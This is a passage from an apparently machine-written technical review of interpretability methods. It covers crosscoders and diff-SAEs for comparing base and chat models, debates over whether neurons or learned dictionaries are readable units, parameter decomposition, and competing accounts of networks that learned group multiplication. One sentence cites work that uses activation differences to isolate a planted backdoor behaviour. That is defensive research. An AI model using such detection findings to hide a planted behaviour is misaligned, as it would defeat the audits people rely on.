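BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, even though the exclusive one lowers its own model's error more. When the researchers selected active latents separately for each model, more chat-only latents appeared, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-only latents that passed latent scaling did not rise.

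Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this competition using artificial data and an L1 penalty. When the dictionary had far more latents than there were true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often. They suggest that training keeps an exclusive latent only if it represents several things, which would explain why exclusive latents in real models were often hard to interpret. To fix this, they reserve a small group of latents for shared content and apply only 0.1–0.2 times the usual penalty to them. This made most exclusive latents interpretable in the models they tested.

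Other crosscoder designs reserve some latents for a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used such a design to compare unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen. Because the reserved latents can write to only one model, their zero length in the other is not evidence that the models differ. On artificial data, this crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false ones.

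Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the real latents by fitting a separate linear map between the models and steering both. Steering with a Qwen latent for Chinese Communist Party positions strongly affected Qwen and had almost no effect on Llama. The latent also appeared with every random seed they tried, while some narrower political latents appeared with only some seeds. They note that Llama may still have learned the concept, since the result concerns only how each model represents it. A linear map that translates rare directions badly could also make a shared representation look exclusive to one model.

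### Simpler ways to compare two models

An SAE trained on the chat activation minus the base activation (a diff-SAE) does not have to use latents to represent what the models share. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared a diff-SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. In the same kind of hybrid test, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so a larger dictionary does not explain the advantage.

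The test suits the diff-SAE, which learns to reconstruct exactly the difference that the test inserts. A diff-SAE alone also can't show whether a concept is new, because an existing concept that strengthens from 0.3 to 1.0 gives the same difference as a new concept with strength 0.7. Dumas and colleagues therefore still needed latent scaling to distinguish these cases. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, likewise found a diff-SAE much better at isolating a planted behaviour, but compared it only with an L1 crosscoder.

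In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools that need no dictionary to reveal the subject of that training. Kassem and colleagues found that their crosscoder roughly matched this approach on three of four kinds of altered model and did worse on the fourth, where training on unrelated numbers had instilled a preference. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders identified the change in at most half of the ten models.

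Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared an SAE-based method with one in which a language model describes behavioural differences between models. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract. An auditor who only wants to know how a chat model behaves differently may therefore not need a dictionary such as an SAE. But a description of behaviour can't show whether chat training created a new representation or made the model use an existing one more often.

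## Neurons or learned dictionaries as the units of a language model

Most of the methods compared so far replace a network's neurons with learned parts. Researchers adopted these methods largely because they thought neurons were unreadable. In 2026 several groups challenged that judgement. If they are right, an analyst could describe an MLP in terms of its neurons, and many of the disagreements between dictionaries would not arise. But choosing neurons also involves assumptions about what a network's parts look like.

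### How neurons came to be judged unreadable

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Single neurons fired on unrelated inputs, and automated explanations of them often fitted poorly. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons.

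Two results from 2023 made the problem look severe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer language model, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project on automated explanations found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recounts both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

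The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer mixes unrelated features because it has too few neurons. On this account, an analyst has to separate the features before studying anything else, and researchers trained SAEs, and later transcoders, to do this. Some researchers still hold this view of neurons. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes each neuron's activation as contributing to several features in a context-dependent way.

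### The classic examples reread

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the evidence. Two examples from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had helped convince the field. In one, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the other, a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing information about cars there for later neurons to recover.

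Cammarata now thinks that the first neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report. He also writes that in the car-and-dog circuit, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019, no later neuron combines the dog neurons in the way that would recover the car. Without such a neuron, the circuit shows only that dog neurons use a car detector as one of their inputs. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the superposition account requires.

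He also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. He kept the model size and training data the same but changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, and he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. When he varied the network's size 300-fold, the smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons with superposition, the smaller versions should have mixed more.

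Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who looked only at the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

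Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to the news summary, MIT Technology Review found several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field.

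Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because an analyst can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the model combines them to write a proof or tell a lie. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Circuits built from neurons

Part of the case against neurons came from earlier circuit comparisons that used the entries of an MLP's output, rather than its neurons' activations, as the baseline for learned latents. The MLP multiplies the activations by a matrix to produce this output, which goes into the residual stream. The residual stream's axes have no special meaning, whereas the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

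Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this choice mattered. They worked at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activation. With m for the average preference, they scored a circuit by

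faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the model's full preference.

Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output entries, but still somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents. The rest of the gap came from how effects were estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's effect over several points between two contrasting inputs, which can give noisy estimates. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. The earlier conclusion that neuron circuits are not sparse therefore depended on which vector researchers examined and how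 they ranked its entries.

The 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between a singular and a plural subject, because the average activations supply whatever the prediction requires in both kinds of sentence.

The same researchers also tested the chat version of the model on questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by steering them. Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder to find a similar Texas step between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Although the models differ, the agreement makes it less likely that the transcoder's learned dictionary created this step.

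### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add if neurons already work this well. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large. The activation is then about

gu = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

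A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input x points along w_gate + w_up, and strongly negative when x points along w_gate − w_up. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron's positive and negative poles can respond to unrelated inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each pole as a separate unit with its own input direction. Both poles write along the same output direction, but with opposite signs.

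They then looked for transcoder latents whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 public transcoders, these neuron-like latents were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the 1B Gemma model, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary but accounted for 57.9% of all latent activations. In the 27B model, the corresponding figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like latents in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's accuracy on an addition task from 94.3% to 30.6%.

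Paulo and Belrose found that SAE latents often do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked which of the recurring latents were neuron-like.

| Latents in the transcoder | Found with both seeds | Neuron-like | Not neuron-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 2,200 |
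| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 11,500 |

The conclusion that most reproducible latents are neuron-like holds for four of the five dictionaries. But the number of reproducible latents that match no neuron increases fivefold as the dictionary grows, and in the largest dictionary they are the majority. Some of them may be combinations of a few neurons. A transcoder may therefore find stable structure that a list of single neurons lacks.

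The number of neuron-like latents also depends on how the encoder is initialised. When the researchers initialised it at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster. The transcoder's objective evidently allows both kinds of dictionary, so the 11% partly results from the random initialisation.

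### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a sparse version of the MLP that kept only its most active neurons. They measured reconstruction by the squared error in the MLP's output, and replacement by the KL divergence between the modified model's next-token predictions and the original's. Without further training, the sparse MLP did badly on both. After they trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, its KL divergence fell below the transcoders', but its reconstruction error remained much higher than theirs.

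The two measures can disagree because later layers do not use every part of the output equally. Suppose an MLP's output is (3, 1) and the later layers use only the second entry. An approximation that returns (1, 1) has a squared error of 4, or 40% of the output's squared length, but leaves the predictions unchanged. One that returns (3, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.25, or 2.5%, but halves the value that the later layers use. The second approximation would score better on the squared error used in standard transcoder training.

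The neurons' advantage is hard to attribute to the neurons alone. The researchers trained the linear map partly on KL divergence itself, whereas standard transcoder training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. They recommend keeping about 64 neurons per layer, which is 0.6% of the 10,240 in this layer of Gemma 3 4B. Keeping so few did not work without the map, so the map must make up for some of what the other neurons contribute.

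Transcoder latents detected specific concepts better than neurons did. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the neuron and the latent that best detected each one. In the text that activated each unit most strongly, the latent was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, even though the neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance.

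A neuron can score highly for a rare phrase even when most of its activations are on other text. If a neuron is active on 1% of all tokens, including every occurrence of a phrase that makes up one token in 100,000, it would score about 0.995, but only one in a thousand of its activations would be on the phrase. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model with many more neurons, the best neuron matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

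In one case, a transcoder seemed to make neurons easier to read. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. The transcoder has latents for red that combine two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such combinations.

### Whether descriptions of neurons predict their activity

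A readable neuron should have a description that lets someone predict what it does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the neuron's uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado".

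AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Like the earlier detection scores for transcoder latents, this figure doesn't show how many of the judge's positive predictions would be false alarms in ordinary text. If 1% of ordinary passages activated a neuron, and the judge correctly classified 95% of the passages that activated it and 95% of those that didn't, only about one in six of its positive predictions would be correct.

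The agents also used their descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. They had evidently identified something that activates the neurons, even if they missed other causes.

The best evidence comes from a simulation in which Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with activity that a model predicted token by token from the neuron's description. In the range where neurons are highly active, this repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the original activity as the best such replacement could. Paulo and Belrose got a much worse result with a transcoder in Pythia 160M, but they replaced all of a layer's latents together, while Tigges and colleagues scored neurons individually. Simulating a whole layer of neurons together would make the comparison fairer.

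Neurons have some practical uses even when their descriptions are incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. These results do not show that most neurons are readable, because a single well-chosen neuron may be enough for either task.

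### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also argue that neurons are sparse. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models to see how many neurons each has to keep.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
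|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises. Reporting only one of these trends would make large models look either cleaner or messier than they are.

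These counts are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that determine which of two verb forms the model predicts, while inneratom-ai counted those that keep the model's predictions on ordinary text almost as good as before. These larger counts show that an analyst who can interpret every neuron may still have to consider hundreds of thousands of them for one token, but they don't show that any single neuron has several functions.

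The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left intact. Counting those neurons, inneratom-ai put the share kept at about 18%. If all the active neurons compete together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the limit.

Routing can also make neurons look selective. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons have little else to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. *The Expert Strikes Back* treats it as an open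 question whether routing reduces superposition in large language models at all.

### What counts as one job

Whether an analyst can claim that a neuron responds to a single subject depends on how much of its activity they count. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on text about other voyages and steam engines. With invented numbers, such a neuron might activate at strength 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and at strength 2 on 900 tokens about the other subjects.

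| Rule for counting activity | Share that concerns the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Only activations above half the maximum | 100% |
| All activations, weighted by squared strength | 74% |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 36% |
| All active tokens, weighted equally | 10% |

The neuron has one function under the first rule but appears to have several under the last. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this effect in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when judged by their strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder's when the researchers also sampled weaker ones.

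Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations does little harm, which is a reason to prefer the stronger ones. But their evidence comes from one mixture-of-experts model. The Gemma 3 models need at least 21.5% of their neurons on each token, so analyzing them requires including weaker activity, where neurons are harder to interpret.

An average can also hide harm to rare behaviour. If the whole 2.9% rise in loss fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by almost three times the average loss across all tokens. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability (2026), a reply by testingthewaters*, says that one purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Such situations may be rare in ordinary text.

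Analysts also have to decide what counts as one concept. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron represents two unrelated concepts if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their contribution to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their measure would not count a neuron whose meaning changes from one text to another.

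Counting poles instead of neurons raises the figure as well. A neuron whose positive side detects one thing and whose negative side detects something unrelated is polysemantic, but it counts as two clean poles. Cammarata's 90% is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.7% of 2023, which also came from a different model and test. He says the exact number depends on such choices and warns against relying on it. About 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures in the small sets he examined more closely, considering only strong activations. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

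Even a complete set of good descriptions could miss the unit the network uses. In the earlier x² example, an accurate description of each of the ten neurons would still omit the squaring they do together.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Neurons could be readable even if other parts of the network are in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. All the layers share the residual stream, which usually has fewer entries than a single MLP has neurons. A neuron can read one direction from the residual stream while its activation function removes weak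 interference, as ReLU did in the three-colour example.

On this view, an SAE for the residual stream could still be useful where a transcoder for the MLP is not. Connections between neurons would also remain hard to read. Turner and colleagues point out that two units can have a large weight between them even though they never interact on real data, because both use the crowded residual stream. An analyst who read the circuit directly from the weights would report a connection the model does not use.

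Linsefors's remaining argument comes from parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. She worked on the method described by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads the input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Training pushes for as few parts as possible to matter on any given input. Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, must not change the network's output much.

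The method, called VPD, searches during training for the most harmful combination of removals. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would find no problem. But removing only one changes the output by 5. VPD would find this and not count both parts as unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders under standard training. The parts it found were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less feature splitting. In the attention layers, the parts typically spanned several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have divided these computations in the wrong places. The researchers also used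 the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. The method allows more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, so its design did not force this result. The result counts against the idea that these MLPs perform more computations than they have neurons. Each part could still involve several neurons, so the result does not show that the parts are the neurons.

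VPD has its own bias towards parts with one input direction and one output direction. It is also unclear whether the result extends to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different parameter decomposition, reports that VPD's parts become uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing those models.

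## Rival algorithms reported for networks that learned group multiplication

Most of the disagreements so far concern networks too large to read in full. In 2023, two research teams reported different algorithms for networks with a single hidden layer. The teams could inspect every weight and run every possible input, so limited access can't explain why they disagreed.

The networks had learned to multiply in a group, which is a set of operations where any two combine into a third and each can be undone by an operation in the set. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where multiplying two permutations means performing one after the other. A subgroup is a smaller set of these operations that is itself a group under the same rule, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset,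 such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 5. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations.

The network receives x and y and gives every possible answer z a score:

score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)) + bias(z)

Neuron i adds a number for x to a number for y, applies a ReLU, and raises or lowers each answer's score by a fixed multiple of the result.

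### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. On this account, the input weights look up ρ(x) and ρ(y), the neurons compute the product ρ(xy), and the output weights score each z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when z = xy, because ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is then the identity matrix.

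In the main S₅ network, two irreducible representations accounted for nearly all the input weights, and the corresponding traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One representation is one-dimensional and records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other, the standard representation, is four-dimensional. Removing the part of the hidden activity that matched ρ(xy) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

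Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and rejected this account. They found that, for nearly every neuron, all the permutations in a coset contributed almost the same value to the neuron's input. Suppose y moves object 5 to place k, and x moves whatever is in place m to place 1. In one neuron they describe, x adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the input, depending on m, and y adds the negative of the value for k. The two contributions cancel exactly when k = m, which is when the product xy moves object 5 to place 1. If the neuron is active, the product does not move object 5 to place 1, and the network can lower the scores of all the answers that do. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons to cover those cases. Enough of these tests together rule out all but one permutation.

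Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional representation, where it is ordinary multiplication of 1 and −1. They also showed that counting the cosets shared by xy and z can produce scores that correlate with the trace.

### One function with two descriptions

Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. Take the six permutations of three objects, and let

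f(g) = u·(ρ(g)v), with u = v = (2, −1, −1)

where ρ(g) rearranges the three coordinates. If g leaves object 1 in place, ρ(g)v equals v and f is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Otherwise the 2 moves to another coordinate and f is −2 − 2 + 1 = −3.

The function f is constant on the cosets of the subgroup that fixes object 1. It also comes from a single irreducible representation. Every permutation maps the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero to itself, and ρ acts on this plane through 2 × 2 matrices. If the plane's first axis points along u, then f/6 is the top-left entry of these matrices.

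The two properties do not always occur together, as the table shows.

| Function of g | Identity | Swap 2 and 3 | Other two swaps | Two rotations | Constant on cosets | One irreducible representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 6 | 6 | −3 | −3 | Yes | Yes |
| Trace of the 2 × 2 matrix | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 if object 1 stays, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

The last function equals 1/3 + f/9, and the constant 1/3 belongs to a different representation, the trivial one that assigns 1 to everything.

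Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the dispute and found both properties in every network they trained on S₅. They proved that a function has both properties exactly when it has the form a·(ρ(g)b), where at least one operation other than the identity leaves b unchanged and b belongs to a finite set of vectors that ρ permutes, which they call a ρ-set. In the example, the ρ-set consists of (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

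This also explained why networks in the first study learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the group's other four-dimensional irreducible representation. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in a ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

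### How the neurons work together

Knowing what each neuron reads does not explain how the network finds the product. Wu and colleagues observed that the neuron for the pair (b, b′) reads b·(ρ(x)a) − a·(ρ(y)b′) and multiplies its activity by −b·(ρ(z)b′) to adjust the score of z. The vector a is the same for all the neurons in a circuit. Since ρ only reorders the set, the total can be rewritten as

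score(z) = −Σ b·(ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) ReLU(a·(b − b′))

where the sum runs over all pairs. The score now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the right answer. In that case, the product b·b′ is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU is zero for exactly those pairs, so they take nothing away from the right answer's score.

For three objects, this circuit needs nine neurons. With a = (1, 0, −1), the correct answer scores 36 on each of the 36 possible inputs, two wrong answers score 9, and the other three score −18. These scores correlate with the trace at 0.89, although no step in the circuit computes a trace. A strong correlation between a network's scores and the trace is therefore weak evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

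### Interventions that fit the wrong account

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks and checking whether accuracy changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. A coset algorithm is impossible in this group because 53 is prime, so its only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
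|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both readings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one reading | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to support it. Stander and colleagues had thought the absolute-value result was especially hard to explain without cosets, because the loss fell as well. Wu and colleagues explain it by writing ReLU(t) as (t + |t|)/2. The t/2 parts cancel when summed over a ρ-set, so using |t| instead of ReLU(t) roughly doubles the scores and makes an already correct network more confident.

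### Proofs as a measure of an explanation

Wu and colleagues then asked how much of a network's accuracy could be proved from each explanation. Their program uses the trained weights and an explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one, and an upper limit on how much the real network's deviations could narrow that gap. In the nine-neuron circuit the margin is 36 − 9 = 27, so a trained version must be right on any input where its deviations narrow the gap by less than 27. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can lower this minimum but cannot raise it above the network's actual accuracy.

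Running a network on every input also proves its accuracy, without any explanation of how the network works. A good explanation should therefore make the proof faster than running every input, while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy. The table gives averages for 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
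| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee for ρ-sets was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest, a difference the average does not show. In many of the failures, the value of *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing, so the explanation did not describe those networks. They still had both properties reported in 2023, so a researcher who had checked only these properties would have believed that they understood all 100 networks.

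A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because it may result from how the informal account was translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary about details the coset account left open, such as some of the output weights. A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation, because it requires the trained weights to be close to those the explanation prescribes, but it can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same idealised weights.

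### What could still separate the algorithms

Multiplying matrices and combining ρ-sets can give the same answers on every valid input, but they differ on inputs that are not permutations. Matrix multiplication is linear in each factor, so if x is halfway between two permutations, a network that multiplies matrices and reads the result linearly should return the average of its scores for those two permutations.

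The nine-neuron circuit does not average its scores when two inputs are averaged. Suppose y is the identity and the input for x is the average of the identity and the swap of objects 1 and 3. Averaging the scores would give 9 to each of those two permutations and −4.5 to the other four. The circuit instead gives all six a score of 0, because its readings of the two permutations cancel before the ReLU. Researchers could run this test on the trained S₅ networks by averaging two input embeddings. If the resulting scores were not the average of the scores for the two separate inputs, the network could still produce ρ(xy) for valid permutations, but it would not be multiplying matrices in general.

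The result may depend on the activation function. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that square the sum of the two readings instead of applying a ReLU. The square of p + q contains 2pq, which multiplies a reading of ρ(x) by a reading of ρ(y), so these networks have the products that matrix multiplication needs. The paper proves that, for any finite group, an idealised form of training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different) and to readings of the form u·(ρ(g)v). The theorem doesn't require v to belong to a set that makes the reading constant on cosets. Representations are therefore the more general description of these neurons, and the cosets in the S₅ networks may partly result from using ReLU.

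Another approach is to compare groups for which the accounts' predictions differ. A forum post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, used two groups of 104 elements whose irreducible representations have identical traces but whose subgroups differ. A classifier given the network's activity identified the product's coset no better than one given only the representations the network used. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because the post tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, whereas most of the circuits Stander and colleagues described use subgroups that are not normal.

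### Counting every valid explanation

The group dispute involved two proposed algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the field's own tests if researchers could try them all. They trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their question is about identifiability, which is whether the data and the stated criteria single out one explanation. It applies to circuits as well as to dictionaries, where D and DR fit the same activations.

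Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of looking for an explanation. The first starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then assigns a logic gate to each neuron in it. They required the circuit to make no errors and each neuron's activation to match what its gate would compute from the gates before it. The second starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers replace one such value with the value from a different input, in both the algorithm and the network. Méloux and colleagues accepted a match only if the algorithm and the network then gave the same output every time.

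One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. A search that started from only two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect matches in the same network, some for each algorithm. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Between two and five neurons per hidden layer, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations that start from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that start from algorithms.

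Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000 because each remaining circuit had more interpretations.

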